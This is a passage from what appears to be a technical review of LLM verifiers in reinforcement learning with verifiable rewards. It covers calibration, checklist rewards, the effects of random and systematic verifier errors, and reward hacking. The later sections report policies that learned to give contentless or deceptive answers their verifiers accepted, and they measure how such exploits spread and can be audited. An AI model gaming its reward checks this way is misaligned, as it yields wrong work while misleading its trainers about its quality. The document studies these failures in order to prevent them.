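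This makes sense because the advantages compare answers to the same question, so if the verifier scores all of them 0.1 too high, the advantages don't change. In 57% of the groups, the answers were all right or all wrong, and the policy could learn little from those groups with either judge. Good calibration isn't sufficient for learning either. A verifier that gave every answer 0.29 would be perfectly calibrated on a set where 29% are right, but every advantage would be zero.

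Calibration can also fail to carry over to new questions. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy only on problems it mostly failed, their judge's average score was 0.28, although 17% of the answers were right. The policy still reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for one trained with the answer key, and the difference is again within the margin of error.

Moving between subjects is the greater concern for a cross-domain verifier. The adjustment fitted on mathematics lowered the error of the company's judge in all four other areas tested, but it raised the ordinary judge's error in all four, including from 0.199 to 0.300 on instruction following. RM-7B produces the ordinary kind of probability, so calibrating it on one subject could raise its error in others. Agnihotri and Kapoor found that about 100 labels from a new area were enough to cut their judge's error on code from 0.142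 to 0.090. At that rate, 48 subjects would need about 4,800 human verdict labels, which is feasible but brings back some of the human labeling the method was meant to avoid.

### Being unsure and being half right

The retaining-wall question in ExamQA has the reference answer "2.67; 1.73". If a policy answers "2.67; 1.50", one of the two safety factors is right, but the answer as a whole is certainly wrong. A calibrated verifier should score it close to 0, while a scheme that gives partial credit would award 0.5.

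Su and colleagues recommend soft rewards for cases where correctness "may be partial or ambiguous", but RM-7B's scores suit only the ambiguous cases, and partial credit has to come from another source. RM-7B learned from a teacher model that was told to reject incomplete answers, so a score of 0.5 mostly reflects uncertainty about whether the answer is correct.

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, produced it with checklists. Their team, at the company Cohere, trained a model to follow instructions that contain several requirements. Another model turns each instruction into $K$ yes-or-no questions, the verifier answers each one with a verdict $v_k$ of 1 or 0, and the reward is the share of requirements met:

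$$R=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_k$$

Suppose the instruction is to write three bullet points about Paris without using the word "travel", and the response meets two of the three requirements. It scores 0.67, the same as the answer in the first example, but here the verifier can give a failing verdict with certainty.

Averaging several verdicts reduces noise. If the verifier's errors on different items are independent, the variance of the reward is at most $\frac{1}{4K}$, compared with up to $\frac14$ for a single verdict on the whole response. The price is a bias, since the policy now earns something for failing. For a failed response, Dash and colleagues prove that the checklist brings the update closer to the ideal one whenever

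$$\big(1-q'+J\Delta\big)^2+\frac{1}{4K}\le 1-q.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the share of requirements the response meets, $q$ is the share of failed responses that a single verdict rejects, and $q'$ is the share of unmet requirements that the checklist verifier rejects. $J$ is the checklist verifier's Youden index, which is the share of met requirements it accepts minus the share of unmet requirements it accepts.

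For gpt-oss-20b, a verifier the team tested, $q=0.662$, $q'=0.717$ and $J=0.590$. With three requirements, the left side is 0.31 for a response that meets one, which is below the limit of 0.34. It rises to 0.54 for a response that meets two, so the guarantee no longer holds. Partial credit is therefore most likely to mislead on near misses, where a policy can earn most of the reward without finishing the task.

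The checklists helped the weaker verifier. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, the policy scored 73.9% before training, 80.8% after training with single verdicts from gpt-oss-20b, and 84.2% with checklists. With the larger gpt-oss-120b as the verifier, it scored 85.6% with single verdicts and 85.0% with checklists. A verifier that can reliably judge the whole response seems to gain little from a checklist.

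Dash and colleagues also tried letting the policy grade its own checklists. The same parameters produced both the responses and the verdicts, so training could raise the reward by making the verdicts more lenient. The policy's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. The team prevented this by continuing to train the policy's judgments on labelled examples and penalizing YES verdicts on responses that had failed overall. The best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps. RM-7B can't become more lenient in this way because its parameters are frozen while the policy trains.

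Another way to limit partial credit is to keep it from ever outweighing correctness. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called HERO, in which a rule accepts or rejects each answer. A reward model also scores each answer's quality, and HERO rescales these scores separately for accepted and rejected answers. In the main setting, rejected answers receive between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05.

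The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 math problems that rules can check easily, then tested it on problems that are hard to check with rules. HERO averaged 66.3%, compared with 57.1% for the rule alone and 54.6% for the reward model alone. The gate seems to be essential. On one of the two test sets, a weighted average of the two signals scored at most 61.4%, while HERO scored 73.2%.

However, a prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that gave only yes-or-no verdicts reached 62.5% in the same setting, closing more than half of the gap between the rule and HERO. When the training problems were ones that rules handle badly, HERO led that verifier by only 2.0 points, 56.5% to 54.5%.

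Grading the rejected answers helped more than grading the accepted ones. On the set where HERO scored 73.2%, the score was 62.2% with no grading, 65.2% with grading only among accepted answers and 68.4% with grading only among rejected ones. Differences between wrong answers can therefore matter, at least when the grades come from a model that judges solution quality, though some of the rejected answers may have been right. RM-7B's scores are much less useful here because they barely indicate which of two clearly wrong answers came closer.

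HERO also gives more weight to questions on which the reward model's scores vary widely. The weight multiplies every reward in a group by the same number, so dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel it. Yet removing the weights lowered the score on that same set from 73.2% to 69.4%. Either the team's version of GRPO leaves out the division, or a difference of almost four points on 250 questions can arise by chance.

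## How much do wrong verdicts harm the trained policy?

Random wrong verdicts mostly slow training, as long as the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The effects of systematic errors are harder to predict. Some do almost no damage, while others ruin the policy even though they were rare when training began.

### How random errors weaken the signal

Let $r^*$ be the reward an answer deserves, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward the verifier actually gives. If the false-positive rate is $\rho^+$ and the false-negative rate is $\rho^-$, a wrong answer earns a reward with probability $\rho^+$ and a right one with probability $1-\rho^-$. One formula covers both cases:

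$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\rho^+ +J\,r^*,\qquad J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

$J$ is the Youden index from the checklist analysis, applied here to whole answers. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for a coin flip, and negative for a verifier that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

Every answer in a group gets the same $\rho^+$ on average, so subtracting the group's average reward removes it:

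$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde r_i-\text{mean}(\tilde r)\big]=J\,\big(r^*_i-\text{mean}(r^*)\big)$$

This leaves the correct advantage multiplied by $J$. The language-model verifier mentioned earlier, from a 2025 study by Cai and colleagues, accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, it also rejected 16.2% of right answers to MATH-500, so $J=1-0.336-0.162\approx 0.50$. A rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of right answers on the same problems and accepted no wrong ones, so its $J$ was about 0.90.

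Suppose the policy gives four answers and only the first is right. With the language model as verifier, the average reward is 0.84 for the right answer and 0.34 for each wrong one. The RLOO advantages average 0.50 and −0.17, half the values that correct verdicts would give (1 and −0.33). Individual groups are much noisier, since all four verdicts are correct only about 25% of the time, and the errors average out only over many groups.

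RM-7B looks much better than this on ordinary answers. When half the answers in a test are right, accuracy equals $(1+J)/2$, so its 94.0% on Yan and colleagues' ordinary set corresponds to a $J$ of 0.88. If its errors were random, they would reduce the policy's training signal by only about an eighth.

### Where the simple scaling breaks

The calculation is exact for methods that only subtract an average. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors change too. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that the errors multiply GRPO's gradient by

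$$\alpha=J\,\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)},\qquad \tilde\sigma=\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)},\qquad \mu=\rho^+ +Jp,$$

where $p$ is the policy's chance of answering the question correctly. For the verifier with a $J$ of 0.50, $\alpha$ is 0.51 on a question that the policy gets right half the time, but only 0.15 on one that it gets right 2% of the time. With correct verdicts, rewards on the harder question hardly vary, so dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the rare success. False positives make the rewards vary much more, and most of that magnification disappears. Under GRPO, a verifier that accepts many wrong answers therefore weakens learning most on the hardest questions.

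Many implementations use clipping, which limits how much one batch can change the probability of a token. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* shows that, with clipping, errors add a second term to the average objective, which pulls a probability back once it has moved outside the permitted range. This pull remains even when $J$ is 0 and the ordinary signal vanishes. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) finds that the pull is negligible if each update is small. The effect of errors also depends on the optimizer, because Adam, the usual choice, rescales each update by the size of recent gradients. A gradient half as large therefore doesn't necessarily produce a step half as large.

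A KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from its initial version, can turn slower learning into a permanent loss of accuracy. The policy stops improving when the penalty balances the reward's push, so a weaker push leaves it closer to where it started. Rad and colleagues' equations predict that, without the penalty, any verifier with a positive $J$ eventually leads to the same accuracy. When the penalty is used, the final accuracy depends on $J$, and longer training doesn't make up the difference.

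### Experiments with flipped rewards

Rad and colleagues tested the role of $J$ by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, using 10,239 problems with unit tests. They flipped the test verdicts at chosen rates, used no KL penalty, and ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems.

| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
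|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The policy improved at every positive $J$, barely changed at $J = 0$, and lost almost all its ability at $J = -0.1$. Training was too short to show whether the runs with noisy verdicts would have caught up.

At the same $J$ of 0.3, false positives lowered the score by 1.4 points more than false negatives did. Rad and colleagues connect this difference to their formulas for late training, but those formulas imply the opposite, that the remaining mistakes should disappear faster when there are no false negatives. The start of training explains the difference better. Their equations make the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers equal to $J/\tilde\sigma$, and false positives make $\tilde\sigma$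 much larger while most answers are wrong. For groups of eight answers, as in this experiment, and a 12.8% success rate on every problem, the gap is about 0.75 with only false negatives and 0.60 with only false positives.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* reports similar tolerance in code. Its main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short programming problems. With a chosen probability, the team inverted every test result for a whole group of 16 answers. The score is the average share of tests passed on 90 validation problems, averaged over two late checkpoints:

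| Groups inverted | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.890 | 0.884 | 0.884 | 0.870 | 0.806 | 0.355 |

With the verdicts inverted for up to 30% of groups, the policy lost at most two points, although the 95% interval at 30% allows a loss of about four. Inverting a whole group is a mild error because it exactly reverses every advantage, and the correct groups outnumber and outweigh the inverted ones. Inverting the verdicts on individual answers at a rate of 10% gave a best score of 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups. Errors on individual answers change which answers in a group score highest.

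The paper also varied false positives and false negatives separately, but this design can't show which is worse. Each kind of error applied to a whole group, so either one alone gave all 16 answers the same reward and left no training signal. The evidence that false positives do more harm at equal $J$ therefore rests mainly on the 1.4 points reported above.

The errors of real verifiers had different effects from random flips. In the same setting, the team replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, the policy's score peaked at 0.704 after about 40 steps, then fell to 0.652 while the reward from the verifier kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, the score peaked much higher and finished near that peak, at 0.869. Both verifiers accepted more than 90% of the right answers from their own policies,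 so the smaller one's weakness was in accepting wrong ones. There was only one run with each verifier, but random errors with a positive $J$ should not produce a falling score alongside a rising reward.

The same error rate can also affect two policies very differently. In a 2025 study described by Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for a share of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% flipped, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, even though $J$ was still 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues found the opposite pattern with other models. With a 30% false-positive rate and a 40% false-negative rate, Qwen3-4B fell from 52.2% to 24.9% on mathematics problems, while Llama-3.2-3B fell only from 52.8% to 52.6%. El Mansouri and colleagues used a KL penalty and no clipping, and Gupta and Joshi note that restoring the clipping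 raised the score of a noisy run by about six points.

### Errors that follow a pattern

A verifier's errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on some feature of the question or the answer, such as its format or length. A policy can learn to produce or avoid such a feature, which changes the error rate as it trains.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors of both kinds to a verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They chose arithmetic because a program can always check the answer. They trained two policies, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, which improved from about 20% to 90% with correct rewards.

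| Verifier error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Flips verdicts at random | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Delay |
| Rejects every right answer written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts answers numerically close to the right one | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing a word that goes with sound working | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing a word that goes with poor working | Collapse |

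The policies avoided the false negatives by changing their style. The verifier that rejected English began with a false-negative rate near 100%, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo got past the language detector in a different way.

False positives had more varied effects. When the verifier accepted near misses, almost every answer earned a reward after about 50 steps, so all the advantages were close to zero and learning stopped. In the two cases where false positives depended on a word, the policy adopted the style of answer in which that word normally appears, rather than just adding the word to its usual answers. One style included proper step-by-step working, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The other replaced the working with an invented result, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the policy was trained with the error-free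 verifier.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a feature $t$. If $S_t$ is the set of answers that have the feature and $A^*$ is the advantage under correct rewards, then

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}A^*(y_i).$$

A positive value means that answers with the feature tend to be better than answers without it. Features with negative values led to collapse if they were frequent, but died out if they were rare, because correct rewards for the other answers made them rarer still. Features with positive values usually led to a plateau, and even rare ones could spread because the policy learned them along with good working.

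A verifier's initial error rate is a poor guide to how much its wrong verdicts harm the trained policy. The team halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted by allowing errors in only one direction. The verifier then made fewer mistakes at the start, but training ended worse, probably because the verifier pushed every estimate the same way. Judged by its false-positive rate or $J$ before training, it would have looked like the better verifier.

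### Wrong reference answers and weak tests

A perfect verifier still gives wrong verdicts if the reference answer is wrong. Earlier studies reported surprisingly small performance losses from training on wrong references, partly because some of the supposedly wrong references were right. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced references in a mathematics dataset with wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, removed any that were actually right, and then trained the same model on the data.

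Compared with training on clean data, accuracy averaged over the test sets fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Given several attempts per problem, the policy trained only on wrong references solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

These errors are damaging because they reward wrong answers the policy already gives often. Suppose the policy gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time. If that wrong answer becomes the reference, the verifier accepts none of the right answers and 57% of the wrong ones, so $J$ is −0.57 on this question. The average $J$ over the dataset can still be well above zero. In training, the policy received 149% more reward from the wrong references than from correct ones, because they matched mistakes it was already making.

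It's less clear that such labels do more harm than random ones. At a 10% rate, the 1.5-point loss is larger than the 0.6 points lost with randomly inverted groups in the coding experiment, but the tasks differ and 0.6 points is within the margin of error. Random reference answers did more harm than either. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as references, the policy finished 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. The claim that random errors are mostly harmless therefore doesn't extend from random verdicts to random reference answers.

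Mistakes in human-written references also harm the trained policy. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

Other systematic errors do much less harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied programming problems whose few unit tests always accept the same wrong programs. After preregistering the main analysis, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems with either the original tests, about three per problem, or about a hundred generated tests per problem. Each condition had five runs of 400 steps, and everything else was the same.

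The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on held-out problems, the policy trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower than the other policy, with an upper 95% bound of 0.75 points on the gap. A check of all 2,821 suspected false positives found that nearly half were wrong programs and the rest reflected problems with the tests, so the small gap isn't explained by the accepted programs being correct.

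The share of false positives stayed level from the first training steps. The wrong programs also varied widely, so there was no single trick to reinforce. Perhaps a program that passes three tests is usually close to correct, so rewarding it still teaches the model something useful. Two other model families showed the same small gap, but all three models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. A stronger model, or one trained for longer, might exploit wrong verdicts more.

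Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude in their survey that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Their evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Verifier accuracy still has some predictive value. In one study they cite, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than before, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

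### Correcting for known error rates

If both error rates are known, a simple adjustment makes the average reward correct again:

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho^+}{J}$$

For the verifier with a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%, an accepted answer gets a reward of about 1.32 and a rejected one gets about −0.67. A right answer then averages $0.838\times1.32-0.162\times0.67\approx1$, and a wrong one averages 0. These rewards have more variance, which grows quickly as $J$ approaches 0.

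In group-based training, this adjustment only multiplies every advantage by $1/J$, here about 2, because subtracting the group's average cancels the $\rho^+$. The effect is the same as raising the learning rate for the reward, or weakening the KL penalty relative to it. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the $1/J$ factor. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without verdict errors.

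Tests of the method used existing reward models and converted their scores to yes-or-no verdicts. The error rates were estimated on a held-out fifth of GSM8K's training problems, with numbers altered in half of the correct answers to create wrong ones. The largest gain came with a reward model that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones, where the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's score from 52.5% to 59.2%. Other gains with the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation were between 2.3 and 4.5 points on GSM8K, and at most 1.5 points on code.

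Two of their results suggest caution. With randomly flipped rewards, the corrected Llama policy reached 71.0%, compared with 65.7% with error-free rewards. Removing a bias can't explain a gain over error-free rewards, so part of the benefit may come from the larger updates. They also applied the adjustment under GRPO without replacing the standard deviation. They had proved that this changes nothing, yet the score fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. If two equivalent methods can differ by 3.7 points, many of the reported gains could be due to chance.

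Cai and colleagues proposed a second correction that needs only the false-negative rate. As Gupta and Joshi describe it, a small verifier rechecks about 10% of the answers that a rule rejects to keep a running estimate of that rate. When the rule rejected certain formats, the policy scored 31.2% with the correction and 20.4% without it. With natural verifier errors, the correction improved scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points over rule-based rewards.

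Both methods assume that errors depend only on whether an answer is right, and in practice both use the same error rates for every question. Zhu and Kang's wrong references violate that assumption. Cai's correction brought no consistent improvement even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates. Rescaling can't help on a question where $J$ is negative, because the reward favours the wrong answer and a larger step only makes the policy learn it sooner. Neither method has a test against false positives that the policy can learn to trigger.

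### What this means for a distilled verifier

RM-7B's errors are unlikely to be random, because it learned them from a single teacher. Distillation may make them more systematic, since a student that always picks the more likely token drops the teacher's occasional errors but makes the common ones every time, as the earlier calculation showed. The student can therefore have a higher $J$ than its teacher and still be riskier to train against.

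Some of these fixed rules would do little harm. If RM-7B rejected "ATP and NADH" where the reference is "ATP and [H]", the policy could learn to write [H]. Its score would rise without its biology improving, but it could still learn from other questions. Rejecting nearly all right answers in one subject would be worse, because the policy would then learn almost nothing there. The overall $J$ would hardly change if the subject were as small as linguistics. The poor mathematics scores of DeepSeek-Math-7B could be a case of this kind.

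Consistent false positives are more worrying, and the main study could easily have missed them. The scores of policies trained with RM-7B kept rising up to 100,000 questions, which seems to rule out a collapse. But the teacher graded those policies, so if it shares RM-7B's false positives, the scores could have kept rising even after true accuracy plateaued.

Correcting RM-7B's rewards would take a lot of labelling for little benefit. El Mansouri and colleagues' conservative bound implies that estimating $J$ to within 10% would take about 1,270 right and 1,270 wrong answers if $J$ is 0.83, the value that matches the teacher's illustrative error rates. Separate estimates for 48 subjects would need roughly 120,000 labels, and the correction would still treat all errors within a subject as random.

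Finding out where the false positives are would be more useful. Zhang did this before training by sampling 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and running the stronger tests on those that passed the weak ones. The results predicted which problems would later produce false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80. For ExamQA, people would have to replace the stronger tests by marking a sample of the answers that RM-7B accepts in each subject. Repeating this late in training would show whether any type of wrong answer had become more common.

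## Can the policy learn to exploit the verifier, and what prevents it?

A policy can learn to produce wrong answers that its verifier accepts, even when the verifier does well on a fixed test. This is called *reward hacking*. Several measures make it less likely or help catch it early, but none rules it out.

### A better verifier that failed in training

In the clearest case, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on about 20,000 of its own judgments that matched GPT-4o's. On answers that the Hugging Face rules had not accepted, the model's average recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73.

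They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with each version as the second stage of the hybrid verifier. At every checkpoint, GPT-4o graded the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions. With the original model, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades. With the fine-tuned one, it did so for about 450 steps and then shot up, while GPT-4o's grades fell steeply. The policy had started giving answers with no mathematical content, and the verifier accepted them. The same thing happened on two other datasets:

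| Training data | Steps before the rewards separated | Score with rules | Score with fine-tuned verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR | about 450 | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-OR1 | about 400 | 58.7% | 55.5% |
| General science | about 200 | 41.4% | 35.9% |

These best-checkpoint scores leave out most of the collapse. Even so, the last one is slightly below the untrained model's 36.4%.

The fixed test did not reveal the problem because it contains only real attempts at the questions. A verifier can grade those correctly and still accept an answer that looks nothing like an attempt. Training is much more likely to produce such an answer, since each step in these runs generated 8,192 answers and reinforced the ones the verifier accepted.

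### How one error takes over

Training can reinforce an error only if the policy produces it and the verifier accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=N\cdot\hat p\cdot\rho^+$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per training step, $\hat p$ is the share of them that contain the error, and $\rho^+$ is the verifier's false-positive rate for that error. If 4% of 256 answers contain the error and the verifier accepts 60% of those, it rewards the error about six times per step. Each reward makes the error more common, so the verifier rewards it more often in the next step.

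GRPO reinforces a wrongly accepted answer more strongly when the verifier accepts fewer of the other answers in its group. Suppose the policy gives eight answers to a question it can't solve, and the verifier accepts one that has no content. That answer gets an advantage of about 2.65. If six of the other seven answers were correct, its advantage would be only 0.38. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, exploitation occurred only on hard questions, although the hard and easy sets also came from different sources. Once wrongly accepted answers fill most groups, correct answers get little advantage.

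On questions the policy can sometimes solve, right answers compete with accepted errors. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work through a simple case with one question and three possible answers: a right one, an accepted error and a rejected one. Let $p_G$ and $p_H$ be the probabilities of the first two, and $p=p_G+p_H$ the chance of acceptance. If each answer has its own adjustable score in a softmax, gradient ascent on $p$ raises the two accepted answers' scores at rates $p_G(1-p)$ and $p_H(1-p)$. The difference between those rates is

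$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G}=(1-p)(p_H-p_G).$$

The verifier gives right answers and the wrong answers it accepts the same reward, but training increases the lead of whichever is more common at the start. If the policy starts with 30% right answers and 10% accepted errors, the errors become rarer relative to right answers, and if the figures are reversed, they become more common. In a real language model, all answers share parameters, so training that favours right answers can also make errors more or less likely.

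Because the policy uses the same parameters for every question, training on one question can also change its answers to others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a tiny model and 64 multiplication problems, for which they could calculate every probability exactly. The verifier always accepted one wrong answer per problem, and they varied only how many problems had the same one. Before training, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. After training, the figure was 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer and 16% when all 64 had the same one. The 16% has a standard error of five points, so it isn't clearly a rise from 13%, but at the next higher learning rate the figure rose by 60 points.

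When the verifier rejects an answer on most problems, the updates from those problems make the policy less likely to give that answer on any problem, including one where the verifier accepts it. This effect disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters. The effect helps explain why answers without content are so dangerous, since the policy can give the same one to any question. It is also consistent with Zhang's result on weak program tests, where the wrong programs that passed varied widely and did little harm.

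### Does RM-7B's one-word verdict protect it?

Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with the 3-billion-parameter xVerify, which gives its verdict without reasoning first. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and the policy performed best near the end of the run. They suggest two reasons. A misleading answer can steer a verifier's reasoning before it reaches a verdict, and training only on right-or-wrong labels may teach a verifier to ignore style.

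Huang's team calls xVerify "discriminative" and the reasoning verifiers "generative". Su and colleagues call RM-7B generative too, but it outputs a single token and learned from plain YES and NO labels, so I expect it to behave more like xVerify. I'm inferring this from its design, because Huang's team didn't train a policy with it. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that, on average across five datasets, RM-7B's teacher model accepted answers without content 66.8% of the time and RM-7B accepted them 1.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 negative examples to RM-7B's training data cut its rate to 0.1% without reducing its agreement with GPT-4o.

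The teacher also gave one-word verdicts in that test, so the format alone doesn't protect a verifier. Reasoning doesn't always make a verifier vulnerable either. When Huang and colleagues let the same 72-billion-parameter model reason, it accepted only 1.2% of their deceptive answers. But they used different deceptive answers, and their prompt left out the question and told the model to reject nonsense. Any of these differences could explain the gap between the two tests. The xVerify comparison is similarly weak because xVerify and the verifier that failed also differ in base model and training data.

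A newer model isn't necessarily a safer verifier. Lyu and colleagues tested models on 14 types of deceptive answer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted one type on 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B, released the same year, accepted each type on at most 1.5%.

The ExamQA results suggest that policies trained with RM-7B didn't collapse into empty answers. The teacher graded ExamQA and often accepts empty answers, so a collapsed policy would probably have scored well above 35.0%, the highest score any of these policies reached.

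### Finding and closing gaps before training

Adding negative examples is probably the easiest way to protect a distilled verifier. The 20,000 examples made RM-7B's training set only an eighth larger, and they needed no teacher verdicts because they were constructed so that the correct label was always NO.

However, a policy that is blocked from one exploit can find another. In each of four runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one type of deceptive answer, and the policy exploited a different type. In two of those runs, they blocked the type that the policy had originally exploited first, which delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps. A single fix can still be enough in some settings. *Gaia2* (2026), which describes a benchmark for AI agents, reports that adding one check on style stopped an agent from exploiting its language-model judge during training for the benchmark.

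Which verifier errors are fixed matters more than how many. Li and colleagues compared two corrections that removed the same number of errors, and the resulting policies differed by up to 38 points in true accuracy. They recommend fixing the mistakes that the model already repeats across questions.

To find those mistakes using exposure, Lyu and colleagues measured how often each verifier accepted each type of deceptive answer on 471 problems, and how often the policy gave such answers in 4,000 samples. Exploitation occurred in 12 of their 36 main runs, and it always began with the type with the highest exposure. The false-positive rate alone identified the type that was exploited first in only six of those 12 runs. Auditing all the verifiers took about 12 hours on one small GPU, while a single training run averaged nearly five hours on a larger one.

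These runs made exploitation artificially likely. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter policy were deceptive, so the team added deceptive answers to its fine-tuning data. Without this addition, no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps. The policy in Huang's study learned to exploit its verifier without such data, perhaps because its batches were 32 times as large and gave rare answers more chances to earn a reward, though each answer also counts for less in a large batch. The audit also covers only types of error that someone has already thought of.

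A second kind of audit checks whether a verifier ranks answers correctly. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measure how often the verifier prefers the worse of two answers with different true scores, counting a tie as half an error. They call this the selection error. They also record whether the verifier scores answers too high or too low on average.

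The task was to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request, which let another program calculate the true quality of every explanation. The policy scored 0.731 before training and 0.871 after training with exact rewards. The main verifier that scored answers too high had a selection error of 0.208 on the initial probe set. In one run with this verifier, the policy's true score fell to 0.667 while the verifier scored it at 0.940. A second verifier that scored answers too high gave the policy 0.974 when its true score was 0.692. Verifiers that scored answers too low could weaken learning, but the policy didn't learn to exploit them.

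One language-model judge had seemed too generous on the policy's early answers, but in the audit it had a selection error of 0.090 and its scores were slightly too low. In a single run, the policy trained with it reached 0.865, about the same as with exact rewards. The main over-generous verifier again harmed the policy in all ten replication runs, clearly in seven, but the loss was 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally. All the policies had about 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the task was narrow.

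For a yes-or-no verifier, the selection error is simple to calculate. In a pair with one right and one wrong answer, the verifier prefers the wrong one with probability $\rho^+\rho^-$ if its errors on the two answers are independent. Adding half the probability of a tie gives

$$\rho^+\rho^-+\tfrac12\big[\rho^+(1-\rho^-)+(1-\rho^+)\rho^-\big]=\frac{\rho^++\rho^-}{2}=\frac{1-J}{2}.$$

RM-7B has a $J$ of 0.88 on ordinary answers, which gives a selection error of 0.06. Selection error therefore adds no information beyond $J$ for this verifier if both are measured on the same answers. It would help to include unusual answers in the test and to check whether RM-7B more often accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones. For ExamQA, people would have to supply the correct verdicts.

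### Rules and penalties during training

Running rules first and the model second doesn't stop reward hacking. Huang and colleagues used this arrangement in all their runs with model verifiers, including the ones that collapsed. An answer without content still reaches the model, and the rules can't overrule the model's YES. The arrangement also takes about a quarter more training time than rules alone.

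A rule that can reject answers the verifier accepts could help. The rules that Lyu and colleagues wrote to detect deceptive answers flagged none of 12,500 genuine mathematics solutions, and such checks take almost no compute. Writing such a rule for ExamQA would be harder, because it could easily mistake a short correct answer for an empty one.

Another common measure is the KL penalty, which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes as the standard bound on reward hacking. In their preprint, Su and colleagues used it to limit the effect of bias in the reward model. They subtract a term from each normalized reward $\tilde r$ that grows as the policy $\pi_\theta$ makes an answer more likely than the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ did:

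$$\tilde r\;\leftarrow\;\tilde r-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},\qquad \beta=0.01.$$

Neither Huang's team nor Lyu's used this penalty, so their runs don't show whether it would have helped. In theory, a weak penalty offers little protection. With plain rewards of 1 and 0, the best policy under the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, an accepted answer gains a factor of about 22,000 over a rejected one. If $\beta$ is 0.01, the factor is about $10^{43}$. With enough training, a wrongly accepted answer could then come to dominate even if it was extremely rare at first. Normalizing the rewards makes the factor even larger.

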